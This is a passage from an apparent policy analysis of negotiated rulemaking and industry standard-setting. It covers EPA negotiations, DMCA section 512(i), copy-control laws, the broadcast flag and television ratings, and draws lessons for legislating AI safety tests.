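Coglianese (2001), in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*, rejected all of Harter's criticisms and held that negotiated rulemaking had neither saved time nor reduced litigation. He seems right that it did not save time or greatly reduce litigation. His earlier article's stronger suggestion, that negotiated rules attract more lawsuits than other rules, rests on too few cases. However, the lawsuits against negotiated rules do not look any milder. Each challenge drew an average of 3.7 petitions, compared with 3.0 for EPA rules in general, and judges decided about a third of the cases in both groups.

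The furniture case is probably the most useful of these for AI standards. Developers and testers could easily agree on a test that puts most of the work on cloud providers or on companies that build products with the models. If those companies have no seat on the committee, it may first learn of their objections from a lawsuit.

### What participants thought

By 2000, Harter was arguing that negotiation produced better rules, and that faster rulemaking and fewer lawsuits had never been its only aims. His main evidence came from interviews by Neil Kerwin, who had studied rulemaking times, and Laura Langbein. In the first phase, they interviewed 101 participants in eight EPA negotiations, and 78% said the benefits of taking part exceeded the costs.

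The sample was weighted towards successful negotiations. Seven of the eight had reached agreement, and only six of the 101 people came from the one that failed. Kerwin and Langbein had also dropped the farmworker negotiation because they had trouble finding its participants. EPA officials gave the process the highest ratings, and environmental groups were noticeably less satisfied.

A second phase added about 50 interviews with people involved in six ordinary EPA rules. In a preliminary draft, 85% of participants in negotiations said their benefits at least equalled their costs, compared with 76% in ordinary rulemaking. The difference was not statistically significant.

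Langbein and Kerwin's 2000 article reported clearer differences on other questions. As Schuck and Kochevar summarise it, participants in negotiations were more satisfied, rated the scientific analysis more highly and learned more from each other. They were also more likely to think they had influenced the final rule. But they spent nearly twice as much of their available resources and were more than three times as likely to complain that the process took too long.

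These answers are consistent if costs and benefits are considered separately. Suppose a company spends $100,000 commenting on an ordinary rule and wins changes worth $150,000. In a negotiation, it spends $200,000 and wins changes worth $260,000. It will prefer the negotiated rule but have good reason to complain about the expense. Its net gain is only $10,000 higher, which would be hard to detect in a survey of 150 people.

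Part of the satisfaction may also come from who the participants were. Agencies look for people willing to negotiate in good faith, while anyone can comment on an ordinary rule. Someone who negotiated for months will probably feel more influential than someone who sent in a comment, whether or not they had more effect on the rule.

In *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, Freeman and Langbein drew a more favourable conclusion from the same interviews. They judged negotiation better at generating information, helping people learn and building trust, and argued that it makes rules more legitimate. But they define legitimacy as how acceptable a rule is to those who helped develop it, so a deal that suited the participants at the public's expense could count as highly legitimate.

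In a later paper, *Responsive bureaus, equity, and regulatory negotiation*, Langbein (2002) found that the EPA appeared more responsive to participants when it negotiated rules. Outcomes were unequal under both procedures, and may have been more unequal under negotiation. Similarly, if developers can afford more experts than anyone else on a safety committee, most members could be satisfied while the best-funded gain the most.

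The finding about learning is more useful to a legislature, because a process that draws out what developers know about their models is worthwhile even if it saves no time. Schuck and Kochevar similarly see negotiated rules in general as a way to get better information and more trust by spending some additional time and money.

### Why internet standards slowed down

Participants in a slow EPA negotiation cannot say whether rival interests or difficult science caused the delay. In *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), Timothy Simcoe tried to separate these two causes using records from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an open organisation that writes many of the internet's technical standards. Its production of standards slowed between 1993 and 2003, while the internet was changing from a mostly academic network into a commercial one.

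Simcoe measured the potential for conflict by the ratio of participants from companies to those from universities and similar institutions, which he called the suit-to-beard ratio. He estimated it from participants' email addresses. He reasoned that an engineer whose employer sells a product has more at stake in the choice of standard than an academic does.

Companies might simply have joined the groups with the hardest problems, which would have been slow anyway. To test this, Simcoe compared standards with documents that the same organisation publishes only to share information or describe experiments. These documents deal with similar technology and go through a similar process, but a company gains less from getting its way in them. If technical difficulty fully explained the delay, a larger commercial share should be associated with delay in both types. Simcoe found the link in the standards,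 and attributed the slowdown to conflicts over who would benefit as the internet became commercial. The war of attrition model predicts this, since a bigger prize makes each side hold out longer.

The comparison is more convincing than the one between negotiated and ordinary EPA rules because both types of document come from one organisation. However, the commercial share is only a proxy for conflict, and a standard that different companies' products must follow exactly may get harder to write for purely technical reasons as more companies join.

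If the result carries over to AI, developers should indeed settle a common reporting format much sooner than a release threshold.

### Selected cases and unmeasured results

Most of the evidence on negotiated rules comes from cases that agencies chose because they expected agreement. This is a problem for anyone designing a mandate, because a legislature that orders a negotiation removes that choice. Congress ordered negotiation of education rules under the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, for example, and wanted parents, teachers, test publishers, civil rights groups and many others involved, on a politically divisive subject. Four non-profit organisations and a parent sued over who had a seat on one of the first committees, although the courts never ruled on whether the selection was proper. Schuck and Kochevar count this case as a failure of the method, which they think works best with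 a moderate number of parties whose interests are clear and opposed.

Agencies have shown little enthusiasm for negotiated rulemaking. The 35 negotiated rules in Coglianese's study made up less than 0.1% of all final rules. The legal scholar Jeffrey Lubbers counted 63 new committees from 1991 to 1999 but only 22 from 2000 to 2007. Schuck and Kochevar found 13 more announcements between December 2007 and April 2013, and statutes required 11 of them. Lubbers attributes the decline partly to the upfront cost and partly to the 1995 closure of the government body that had promoted the method.

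The averages for time and lawsuits also leave out abandoned negotiations. Of the 48 negotiations that had ended by the time of Coglianese's study, agencies had abandoned 13, or 27%. That figure is not the rate of disagreement, because some agencies dropped the rule for other reasons, while others issued a final rule after the talks had broken down. The EPA gave up on negotiating two rules and wrote them in the ordinary way, and opponents challenged both in court. If it had continued those talks, the record of negotiated rules might look worse.

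The biggest gap in this research is that it doesn't show whether the rules worked. Coglianese measured how many days rulemaking took and how many lawsuits followed, while Langbein and Kerwin measured participants' opinions. Neither study compared pollution, illness or accidents under negotiated and ordinary rules. Harter claimed that negotiated rules were stricter and cheaper to carry out, but he relied on interviews that recorded only what participants believed.

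Individual cases show why participants' belief in a rule isn't enough to establish that it is sound. William Funk, a law professor who studied the EPA's negotiated standards for wood stoves, concluded that the parties had used scientific data as bargaining chips and that the agency then presented the deal as the product of reasoned analysis. The car, oil and renewable fuel industries and environmental groups all supported the cleaner petrol rule, and one report called the agreement nearly "litigation-proof". After the new petrol went on sale, drivers complained of headaches and dizziness, and an additive that refiners used to meet the standard turned up in groundwater. An agency working alone might have made the same mistake, but getting all the parties to agree had not exposed it beforehand.

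## Standard technical measures in US copyright law: a case with no fallback

If a negotiated rulemaking fails, the agency can still write the rule itself. Section 512(i) of US copyright law leaves online services and copyright owners to agree on technology to combat infringement, and no agency decides for them if they don't. More than 25 years after Congress passed it, they have not agreed on a single measure.

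### The 1998 bargain

In the 1990s, websites risked crippling damages for copyrighted material that their users posted. The *Digital Millennium Copyright Act* (1998) limited this risk by creating four safe harbours, for services that transmit users' material, keep temporary copies of it, host it or link to it. A service that meets the conditions owes no damages for its users' infringements, although a court can still issue limited orders against it. The U.S. Copyright Office (2022) explained in a letter to two senators that Congress wanted the internet to grow but also wanted services to help copyright owners fight piracy.

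Two conditions apply to all four safe harbours. A service must have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers, and must reasonably carry it out. It must also accommodate, and not interfere with, "standard technical measures", the law's term for agreed technology that copyright owners use to identify or protect their works. In the Second Circuit's *BWP Media USA Inc. v. Polyvore, Inc.* (2019), Judge John Walker quoted an earlier ruling's example of such a measure, a digital version of the © symbol that would make upload software reject the marked file.

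The definition has five main parts. The U.S. Copyright Office has given its view of each in its 2020 study, *Section 512 of Title 17*, and in the 2022 letter.

| What the law requires | What people dispute | The Copyright Office's view |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright owners use the measure to identify or protect works | Whether a tool that only services run can count | The wording may exclude such tools |
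| A broad consensus of copyright owners and service providers | Whether this means a majority, a larger majority or everyone | Substantial agreement, not unanimity |
| Development in an open, fair, voluntary, multi-industry standards process | Whether every industry must join in, and whether one company's invention can qualify | Only the industries directly affected need to agree; Congress should let private inventions qualify |
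| Availability to anyone on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms | Whether a company must share its own tool | No; a tool that its owner won't share simply doesn't qualify |
| No substantial costs or burdens for services | How to judge what is substantial | Congress should list factors, such as how much infringement a service has |

Services and copyright owners can therefore each block a measure by withholding consent, and a company that owns a suitable tool can block it by refusing to license the tool. Even if a measure qualifies, the duty on services is fairly light. In the Office's view, a service must make it possible for copyright owners to use the measure and must not hinder them, but it doesn't have to run the measure itself.

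The congressional committees that wrote the law in 1998 expected quick results. They "strongly urge[d]" everyone affected to start talks "expeditiously", and thought that either established standards bodies or ad hoc groups could do the work. Their model was DVD copy protection. Film studios could force DVD player makers to negotiate because the studios owned patents that the makers needed, but copyright owners had no similar power over websites. Congress did not set a deadline, choose anyone to convene the talks or say what would happen if they failed.

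### A reward that services already had

In the bioweapon example, developers get a safe harbour only if they agree on a test. Under section 512(i), by contrast, services have had a safe harbour since 1998, and agreeing on a measure would only add a condition for keeping it.

Suppose the safe harbour is worth $100 million a year to a video site, and accommodating a standard measure would cost the site $2 million a year. The site would also face a 1% chance each year that a court would find it had interfered with the measure and remove its protection. Agreeing to the measure would then cost the site an average of $3 million a year, while refusing would cost it nothing. Copyright owners could offer to pay the $3 million, but the law gives them nothing to threaten the site with. The site prefers no standard at all, so in the bargaining models it never has a reason to concede.

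The Copyright Office's 2020 study found that "not a single technology" had become a standard technical measure, which fits this prediction. The study took five years and drew on tens of thousands of written responses, nine empirical studies and public roundtables in three cities.

### Four explanations for the failure

In 2021, Senators Thom Tillis and Patrick Leahy asked the Office to look into the lack of standard measures. Its inquiry the next year drew 57 comments. Most of those who addressed the question thought that no existing technology qualified as a standard measure. A few, including the recording industry's trade association and Pex, a company that sells technology for identifying content, thought that existing tools for recognising works or searching the web for copies already met the definition.

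Copyright owners mostly blamed the services' incentives. They argued that services could prevent any standard by refusing to join a consensus, and that a company with a good tool would rather keep it to itself or license it on restrictive terms. This reasoning is sound, and the Office accepted that the threat of losing the safe harbour may discourage cooperation. But the evidence is indirect, since the commenters did not identify a serious negotiation that services had abandoned. A software industry association quoted in the 2020 study said that the process Congress had in mind never took place. Services may have blocked an agreement by never starting to negotiate one.

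The vague definition, which many commenters also blamed, probably made agreement harder without being the main obstacle. Web crawlers, programs that search sites automatically, are a test case. Copyright owners use them to look for infringement and services use them to index the web, though some sites block them. In 2020 the Office could see nothing that stopped crawlers from qualifying except the lack of a forum where people could vote to recognise them. Clearer wording might have helped crawlers, but it wouldn't have created that forum. Parties that wanted a standard could also have avoided the ambiguity by meeting the strictest reading of the law.

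Google and other technology companies pointed instead to the variety of sites on the internet. A measure that suits a video site may be useless to a discussion forum or an online encyclopaedia. Even a representative of the film studios' trade association gave a similar explanation at a 2016 roundtable, noting that file-sharing between users' computers didn't exist when Congress passed the law. Variety is a good reason to doubt that one measure could suit every site, but a weaker reason for having no measures at all, since Facebook, SoundCloud, Twitch and Vimeo all used systems that recognise recorded music. Those services and the record companies could have tried to agree on a standard for music alone.

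The remaining explanation, offered in different versions by Amazon, Google and library groups, was that private tools had made a standard unnecessary. But the trade associations for film, music and publishing companies still wanted the government to designate measures, even though large copyright owners had the best access to private tools. The associations would have had little reason to ask if those tools had met all their members' needs. Individual artists often had no access to the tools.

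The incentive explanation fits the evidence best because it accounts for why services built technology that went beyond the law's requirements but didn't turn any of it into a standard that could make them lose their safe harbour. A single law isn't enough evidence to tell how much each cause contributed, though, and a standard for text or photographs might have been difficult even with willing parties. The incentive problem could easily recur in AI law. If a legislature protected AI developers from liability immediately and asked them to agree on a safety test later, the developers would have the same reason never to agree.

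### Content ID and who can use it

Without a standard, large services built or bought their own systems. The best known is Content ID, which belongs to Google's video site YouTube. Systems of this kind work in four steps:

- A copyright owner supplies a copy of a song or film, along with information about who owns it.
- The system turns the copy into a digital fingerprint, a compact description that software can search for.
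- It compares new uploads with its database of fingerprints.
- When it finds a match, it applies a response that the service and the copyright owner have agreed on, such as blocking the upload or leaving it up and earning money from it.

Many services buy a similar system from Audible Magic, which Google also used before it developed Content ID. These systems depend on good data. SoundCloud told the Copyright Office that copyright owners must supply reference files promptly and resolve conflicting ownership claims. Sony's music company said that the better a filter is at removing popular infringing material, the more it annoys the service's users.

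A standard technical measure would have to be available to anyone on reasonable terms, but the owner of a private system can restrict who uses it. In a separate letter on voluntary tools, the U.S. Copyright Office (2022) reported that access can depend on having a licensing agreement with the service, which individual artists rarely have the market power to obtain. Some copyright owners complained that they had to license their work to YouTube before they could use Content ID. The letter followed a consultation that drew more than 6,000 comments, and participants did not agree on how to widen access.

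Small services have trouble too. The Organization for Transformative Works, a non-profit, said that it couldn't build such a system and almost certainly couldn't afford one. The film studios' association replied that a site with few infringing files can check them by hand, but a site with too many for that should use technology whatever its size. Medium-sized services are probably in the worst position, because they can have a serious infringement problem without a large company's budget. Buying a system may not solve this, because the Copyright Office warned that suppliers might face little competition, though it did not investigate their prices.

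Fingerprinting can also lead to mistakes, because it can show that a video contains a film clip but not whether the person who posted it had a licence or was lawfully using the clip in a review. Several small creators told the Office that systems had wrongly flagged their work. One said that reversing a false match could take weeks, during which the video's revenue went to the company that had claimed it. These individual complaints don't show how common such errors are.

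Services use these systems, but it is harder to say how well they work. The Office noted that much of the data on how services handle infringement is private. If many companies had developed a standard together, it might have come with shared accuracy tests, although section 512(i) does not require them.

### Photographers ask the courts for a standard

Some copyright owners tried another approach, based on the metadata that photographers often embed in image files, such as the copyright owner's name. Many websites remove this metadata when a user uploads an image. If metadata were a standard technical measure, those websites could lose their safe harbour.

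Early rulings gave little guidance. In 2007 a federal appeals court told a lower court to decide whether a company had interfered with a standard technical measure by blocking copyright owners' access to a website. In 2012 a New York court ruled that a photo service had not interfered with such a measure by offering editing tools, even though some users removed watermarks with them. In a 2014 case against the online shop CafePress, a California court left open whether metadata qualified as a standard technical measure. The EFF, a digital rights group, filed a brief arguing that metadata did not qualify and that the uncertainty could lead to expensive lawsuits (EFF, 2014).

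Judge Walker examined the question more closely in the Polyvore case. Polyvore let users clip pictures from other websites and arrange them in collages. At least 79 of BWP's celebrity photographs appeared on the site, and BWP argued that Polyvore had lost its safe harbour by removing their metadata. Its main evidence was a set of guidelines by Adobe, Apple, Canon, Microsoft, Nokia and Sony.

Walker found this evidence far too weak. Six hardware and software companies were not a broad consensus, and BWP had not shown that copyright owners agreed with them. Under the guidelines, keeping metadata was a goal, and deleting it could be a "legitimate design choice". Walker also put the burden of proof on BWP, because BWP asserted that a standard existed. He added that courts could not create a standard, since the law reserves that job for an industry process. The other two judges agreed that BWP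 had not shown that Polyvore lost its safe harbour by removing metadata, but the court sent the case back on other issues.

The same court, the Second Circuit, reached a similar result in February 2026 in *McGucken v. Shutterstock, Inc*. A photographer sued the image library Shutterstock after other people uploaded 337 of his photographs. Shutterstock automatically removes metadata from every image, and says it does so mainly to avoid viruses and the spread of personal information. The photographer's expert said that photographers rely on metadata to organise and track their work. The court said this was not evidence of a consensus, or of any standards process that could have produced one. According to law professor Goldman's *Pre-Publication Content Moderation Can Disqualify Services from the DMCA 512(c) Safe Harbor* (2026), "nothing does" currently meet the definition.

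These rulings seem right on the wording of the law, but they mean lawsuits cannot make up for the missing fallback. To win, a copyright owner must prove that services joined a consensus, so services can defeat the claim by never joining one.

Shutterstock may still lose its safe harbour for a different reason. The court sent back to the lower court the question of whether Shutterstock's staff choose images so selectively that it no longer stores them at its users' direction. Goldman objects that this will discourage services from checking uploads, and that nobody can tell which checks are safe. The objection about uncertainty matters to a legislature that wants to offer a safe harbour in return for concessions, because companies will concede less for protection they can't count on.

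### Three small amendments

In its 2022 letter on standard technical measures, the Copyright Office recommended three changes to section 512(i). The first would define "broad consensus" and "multi-industry" to mean substantial agreement among the industries directly affected, so a measure for sound recordings, for example, wouldn't need the support of photographers. The second would replace "developed" with "designated", so that a tool one company invented could become standard if enough others later accepted it. The third would add a list of factors for deciding whether a measure costs services too much.

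These changes would make it easier to recognise a measure that people already wanted, and would probably help a standard for music most. They would do little to change the services' incentives, because the video site in the example would still avoid $3 million a year in costs by refusing to agree. The Office acknowledged that copyright owners and services could each still block a measure, and that nobody could designate a company's tool without the company's consent.

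Several commenters suggested changing the penalty instead, so that a service would not lose its whole safe harbour for failing to accommodate a measure. That would address the problem more directly. If the site risked a $1 million fine instead of losing protection worth $100 million, the expected legal cost of a standard would fall from $1 million a year to $10,000. The site would still have to pay $2 million to accommodate the measure, so it would need another reason to agree. The Office was open to the idea but had no specific proposal, and many commenters opposed it.

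The Office also considered having the government choose the measures. In 2020 it had suggested that Congress might give it authority to oversee their development, but by 2022 it had changed its mind. It said it lacked the staff and technical expertise to judge tools for every creative industry, and that no realistic budget increase would be enough. A single set of rules might fit few services, while separate rules for each kind of service could become unmanageable. Even the film studios' association, which supported government designation, worried that services with advanced systems might drop to the official minimum.

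One commenter proposed repealing the provision. The Office thought this premature, because section 512(i) was part of the original bargain, had caused no proven harm and might still become useful. But a provision that has no effect can still do harm if lawmakers assume that it has dealt with the problem.

### The SMART Copyright Act

Tillis and Leahy had already proposed a stronger remedy in March 2022. Their bill, the *SMART Copyright Act of 2022*, would have given section 512(i) something like a fallback. In its summary of the bill, Tillis's office argued that existing law discouraged cooperation because services "cannot risk losing their valuable safe harbors".

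The bill would have loosened the definition of a standard technical measure, so that the relevant companies could agree on one for a single industry or type of work. It would also have let the Librarian of Congress, who oversees the Copyright Office, designate measures without any consensus:

- Within a year of the law's passage, and every three years after that, anyone with a stake could propose a measure.
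- The Librarian could reject the proposal or open it to public comment and at least one hearing.
- The head of the Copyright Office would consider 11 factors, including cost, privacy, security, competition and the effect on criticism and teaching, and consult other agencies.
- If the Librarian designated the measure, services would have at least a year to implement it, and could appeal to a federal court.

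A hosting service that ignored a designated measure would keep its safe harbour but could owe damages. In a first case, a copyright owner could claim between $200 and $25,000 per violation, up to a total of $150,000, instead of proving actual loss.

This fallback had some weaknesses. The Librarian could act on a proposal but didn't have to, so services might have doubted that the Librarian would act. The Librarian also had to reject any proposal for a privately owned tool unless its owner supported it, so Google could have kept Content ID out of the process. The 11 factors covered many side effects but did not expressly include how accurately a measure identifies copyrighted works.

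The penalties might also have given services a reason to avoid agreement. They could still lose their safe harbour for ignoring a measure they had negotiated, but would owe only damages for ignoring one the Librarian had designated. But the duty to accommodate a designated measure was heavier, because the bill defined it to include implementing the measure. Services that expected to comply might therefore have preferred to negotiate, while those that expected to be sued might have preferred to wait for the Librarian.

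Copyright owners welcomed the bill. The Copyright Alliance's *A SMART New Approach to Combatting Piracy* presented it as a way to get services to use effective tools consistently. The think tank R Street joined a letter from 32 organisations, companies and academics opposing the bill. The signatories argued that the Copyright Office had no engineering expertise, that the government would be favouring some technology suppliers over others, and that services would face new rules and lawsuits every three years. They also predicted that determined infringers would get around any designated measure within months. They gave no evidence for this, but if they were right, a three-year cycle would be a slow way to respond.

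The Library Copyright Alliance (2022) called the bill unnecessary because the largest platforms already used technical measures. That was true, but it did not help artists who had no access to those measures. Goldman raised the more serious concern that copyright owners have outsized influence on the Copyright Office's procedures and would use those procedures to win what they had failed to get from Congress in 1998. If he is right, the bill would have reversed the holdout problem, because copyright owners who expected the Librarian to give them a better measure would have had little reason to compromise with services.

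Congress never voted on the bill. *US SB3880*, a page on the legislative tracking service LegiScan, lists no Senate action after the bill was referred to the Judiciary Committee on the day Tillis and Leahy introduced it. A House version followed on 14 December 2022, six days before the Copyright Office advised against giving the Office this job. LegiScan's *US HB9541* records that the House version died in committee. In August 2026, the Copyright Office's web page *Standard Technical Measures and Section 512* still listed the December 2022 letter as the latest step.

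## Copy control, television ratings and anti-piracy codes: cases with a regulator in reserve

In several other negotiations over copying and broadcasting, the parties were under some pressure to agree, unlike in the talks that section 512(i) calls for. Either a stalemate was already costing both sides money, or a regulator was ready to write the rules if the parties didn't.

### The digital tape deal

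A cassette copied from another cassette picks up hiss, which limited how far home copying could spread. Digital audio tape removed that limit in the late 1980s, because a copy of a copy sounded as good as the original. Record companies wanted recorders that blocked copying, and two bills in 1987 would have required them. CBS Records had a candidate system called Copycode, which worked by removing part of the sound signal.

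Both industries demonstrated Copycode to Congress. As DeConcini (1990) recalled in *Digital Audio Tape Recorder Act*, the record companies' version did no audible damage and the electronics makers' version obviously did. The legislators couldn't tell which demonstration to believe, so they asked the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, to test the system. According to the House Judiciary Committee's report *Audio Home Recording Act of 1992* (1992), the laboratory found that Copycode harmed the sound, sometimes failed to stop copying and was easy to get around. The industries moved on to a different design, the Serial Copy Management System, which leaves the sound alone:

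- A buyer can make any number of digital copies from a purchased disc.
- The recorder marks each of these as a copy.
- When a recorder reads that mark, it refuses to make a further digital copy.
- Music from an analogue source carries no readable mark, so the recorder allows one extra generation.

Record companies and electronics makers announced an agreement on this system in Athens in July 1989, and a bill based on it reached Congress the next spring. Songwriters and music publishers had not been part of the deal. They wanted royalties, which the bill did not provide. In July 1990, a month after Sony began selling the recorders in the United States, they sued the company for contributing to copyright infringement. All the groups then negotiated together and settled in June 1991.

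Congress enacted their settlement as the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. The Act protected electronics makers from copyright suits over their recorders, and consumers from suits over noncommercial home copying of music. It gave the music industry mandatory copy control and a royalty of 2% of the wholesale price of each digital recorder, usually capped at $8, plus 3% on blank media. Two-thirds of the money went to record companies and performers, and the rest to songwriters and publishers.

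No regulator had threatened to write this deal. Both sides were losing from the stalemate, and neither could be sure of winning in court, since the Supreme Court had allowed home taping of free television in 1984 without deciding about music. According to a Senate report quoted in *The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992* (Hull, 2002), the music industry was receiving no royalties while the threat of lawsuits kept new products off the market. Hull also notes that by 1990 three of the six biggest record groups belonged to companies with an interest in digital recorders. Sony, for example, had bought CBS Records in 1988. A company with businesses on both sides of a dispute has less to gain from either side winning, which in Farrell and Simcoe's model shortens the delay.

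### A deal that missed the computer

The agreement was much less useful than the effort behind it suggests. Neither digital tape nor Sony's next format, MiniDisc, caught on with American consumers. Copy control was probably not the main reason, because the machines cost far more than analogue ones and record companies released little music for them. Royalties from late 1992 to the end of 1996 totalled just under $2 million, according to Hull's figures. Kraut (1992) reported in *The Audio Home Recording Act* that the music industry believed home taping cost it more than $1 billion a year. Royalties reached $5.4 million in 2000, after home CD recorders became popular.

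By then, people were copying music on computers. The Act covers only devices whose recording function is designed or marketed primarily for copying music, and the Senate committee that reviewed it had expected this definition to exclude the typical personal computer. In 1998 record companies tried to stop sales of the Rio, a portable player that copied MP3 music files from a computer. They lost in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc* (1999). Judge O'Scannlain held that a computer's hard drive, which also contains programs, is not a "digital musical recording" under the Act, so the rules do not cover a device that copies from it.

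A lower court had worried that any recorder could avoid the Act if its maker routed the music through a computer. O'Scannlain conceded that it might, but wrote that the Act "seems to have been expressly designed to create this loophole". Copy control would also have done nothing useful on the Rio. MP3 files generally carried no copying marks, so a compliant recorder would have treated them as originals and allowed more copies, whereas the Rio could not pass its files on. Frankfurt Kurnit's *I'm in Love with My Car and the Digital Audio Recording Device* describes a later ruling that applied the same reasoning to music stored on hard drives in cars.

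Kraut had expected the 1991 bill to keep up with technology because its definitions included devices "now known or later developed", but that phrase wouldn't have closed the gap, which came from the test of a device's main purpose. An AI law could repeat the mistake by applying a negotiated test only to models sold mainly for biology, when a general-purpose model might give an attacker the same help.

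### Video recorders and DVDs

Film studios had earlier protected many videotapes from copying with a system from the company Macrovision. It added pulses to the video signal that upset a recorder's automatic adjustment of signal strength, so the copy played back distorted. This worked only if the recorder responded to the pulses, and a manufacturer could design one that didn't.

The 1998 copyright act closed that gap. Section 1201(k) of title 17, as it stands in the U.S. Code (2011), gave manufacturers 18 months to make new analogue video recorders respond to the system. In return, it barred studios from using the system to stop viewers from taping free television or making a first copy of a programme on a subscription channel, though they may use it on rented or purchased tapes and on pay-per-view programmes. Professional recorders and second-hand machines are exempt.

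Electronics makers also gained a broader clause, which states that the law does not otherwise require them to design products to respond to any particular protection measure. Representative Tom Bliley, who chaired the House Commerce Committee, presented the video rule to the U.S. Congress as a single, carefully defined exception. He also recalled that a widely used analogue protection system, as first proposed, could have caused visible faults on some television sets, and that electronics makers had helped to fix it. Congress was imposing a technology that companies had already tried in real products, which is much easier than ordering an industry to invent one. But this also meant that the mandate arrived when videotape was about to decline.

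Film studios protected DVDs from copying without any mandate for the technology. They were unwilling to release films on disc without protection, and players would not sell without films. The studios, electronics makers and computer companies settled on the Content Scramble System in 1996. It encrypts the film, and manufacturers can get the decryption keys only by signing a licence that also restricts how their players may output the picture. A company that refused to sign could not legally make a player for the studios' discs, so it gained nothing by holding out.

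The system lasted about three years before a program called DeCSS, released in 1999, let computer users decrypt the discs. Courts applied the 1998 act's ban on tools for breaking copy protection and ordered one website to stop distributing the program, but copies had already spread. DVD sales still grew. The agreement got the studios to release their films and the manufacturers to build protected players, but it gave weak protection against determined copiers.

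### The Hollings bill

Internet file-sharing led the studios to ask for much more. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in February 2002, published as *Protecting Content in a Digital Age* (2006), the chairman, Ernest Hollings, complained that industry talks had gone on for years with little result. He thought that some technology companies were stalling because a common standard would replace products they already licensed, and that others profited from equipment used for piracy. Senator John Kerry similarly blamed the slow progress on the companies' hopes for market share.

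Hollings introduced his bill, the U.S. Senate's *Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act* (2002), three weeks later. It comes close to a textbook negotiated mandate:

- **Parties.** Representatives of device makers, consumer groups and copyright owners had to agree on security standards and on rules for when copyright owners could restrict copying.
- **Content.** The standards had to be reliable, resistant to attack, upgradable and not prohibitively expensive, among other things, and any software in them had to be open source. The copying rules had to take account of fair use and let people record television at home.
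- **Deadline.** After six months, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would report to Congress on whether the talks were making progress in good faith and whether they needed more time. After 12 months, it would decide whether the parties had reached an agreement that met the criteria.
- **Agreement.** If they had, the FCC would turn the agreement into a binding rule.
- **Fallback.** If they had not, the FCC would write the standards itself, after consulting the same groups and the head of the Copyright Office.
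- **Enforcement.** Once the rule took effect, nobody could sell a new digital media device without the standard technology.
- **Revision.** The parties could change the technology if someone broke it or if something better came along, and in an emergency could tell the FCC afterwards.

The criteria would have stopped the parties from meeting the deadline with an empty agreement. The bill was vaguer about who counted as a representative and whether they all had to consent. It also exempted the talks from the federal law on advisory committees, which normally requires open meetings. The exemption mentioned groups of device and copyright representatives but not consumer groups, although their consent was supposed to be necessary.

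The timetable gave opponents of a standard a small incentive to block an agreement. With an agreement, the FCC had 30 days to start its rulemaking and 180 days to finish. The rule took effect a year later, so the ban on other devices would begin about 31 months after the bill became law. Without an agreement, the FCC had a year to finish, which moved the ban to about month 37. A computer maker that wanted no standard would therefore have had reason to refuse, since this delayed the ban by six months, unless it expected the FCC's version to be worse.

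Few companies had to make that calculation, because the bill never looked likely to pass. Its definition of a digital media device included any hardware or software that reproduces copyrighted works in digital form, so the bill covered practically every computer. The CCIA (2002), a computer industry association, objected the next day that manufacturers would need FCC approval to improve their products and that illegal copying would continue anyway. Intel's chairman, Andrew Grove, called the bill a bigger threat to his industry than the recession.

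*Two Views of Copyright Protection* (Long 2002) reports that by September the bill had no counterpart in the House. The Bush administration had voiced concerns, and press reports said that Patrick Leahy, whose Judiciary Committee had jurisdiction over part of the bill, was opposed. The bill expired with that Congress. Hollings had made the rule so burdensome that the technology companies fought to prevent it, and they succeeded. As the threat model suggests, a narrower bill with a better chance of passing might have worried them more.

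### The broadcast flag

One part of the dispute, over the copying of digital television broadcasts, seemed closer to a settlement. Digital television stations broadcast without encryption, so anyone with a suitable receiver could record a programme perfectly and put it online. Studios proposed adding a marker, the broadcast flag, to the signal. Receivers that detected it would record and output the programme only through protected technologies. At the February hearing, Senator Ted Stevens said that the industry expected an interim agreement by 31 March 2002.

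The working group of studios, electronics makers and computer companies reported in June instead. Most participants accepted the flag as a technical marker, but they still disagreed about which recording and output technologies receivers could use and who would approve them. Much more money was at stake in the second dispute, because approval could decide which company's technology went into every television.

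In November 2003 the FCC stepped in and required receivers made from July 2005 to comply with the flag. The following year it approved 13 protection technologies. Libraries and consumer groups challenged the rule, and in May 2005 the federal appeals court in Washington struck it down in *American Library Association v. FCC*, less than two months before it was due to take effect. The court held that Congress had given the FCC power over the transmission of broadcasts, but not over what a device does with a programme afterwards.

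Studios asked Congress to give the FCC that power, but Congress did not, and the agency deleted the rule in 2011. The Hollings bill would have supplied the missing authority. The outcome probably surprised companies that had spent two years preparing for the flag. Any legislature that plans to rely on an existing regulator risks the same gap in authority. The FCC's power over electronics did not extend to what a television does with a recording, and a consumer protection agency's general powers may not extend to banning the release of an AI model.

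Nobody knows how well the flag would have worked. The signal was unencrypted, so a receiver made outside the United States or built at home could have ignored the flag. People could also have recorded from an analogue output and converted the recording back to digital. The Hollings bill was also meant to address that problem, which Congress was still discussing a few years later at a hearing called *The Analog Hole*.

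### Television ratings

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 produced a quicker agreement. It required new televisions with screens of 13 inches or more to contain a V-chip, a circuit that lets parents block programmes by rating. American television had no common ratings at the time. The Act gave the industry one year to create a system that the FCC found acceptable and to agree to transmit the ratings. If the industry failed, the FCC would appoint an advisory committee and issue recommended ratings based on the committee's advice.

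This fallback was legally weak. The FCC could have required broadcasters to transmit a programme's rating if it had one, but the Act did not let it force anyone to rate a programme. Any official system would probably also have faced a long court battle over free speech. The industry had other reasons to cooperate, including pressure from President Clinton and the possibility of stricter laws, such as limits on the hours when stations could show violence.

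A group led by Jack Valenti, the head of the film studios' association, sent the FCC a set of age-based ratings in January 1997, about three weeks before the deadline. They ran from TV-Y, for all children, to TV-MA, for adults. Parents' groups objected that the ratings did not describe what was in a programme. After further talks, most of the industry agreed in July to add letters for violence, sex, coarse language and suggestive dialogue, and leading members of Congress agreed to hold off on new legislation. NBC refused to use the letters. The FCC accepted the revised system in March 1998, about 13 months after the deadline.

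The standard improved in the second round because the FCC had to find it acceptable and critics were organised enough to object. A law that required only that the industry meet the deadline would have left parents with the January version.

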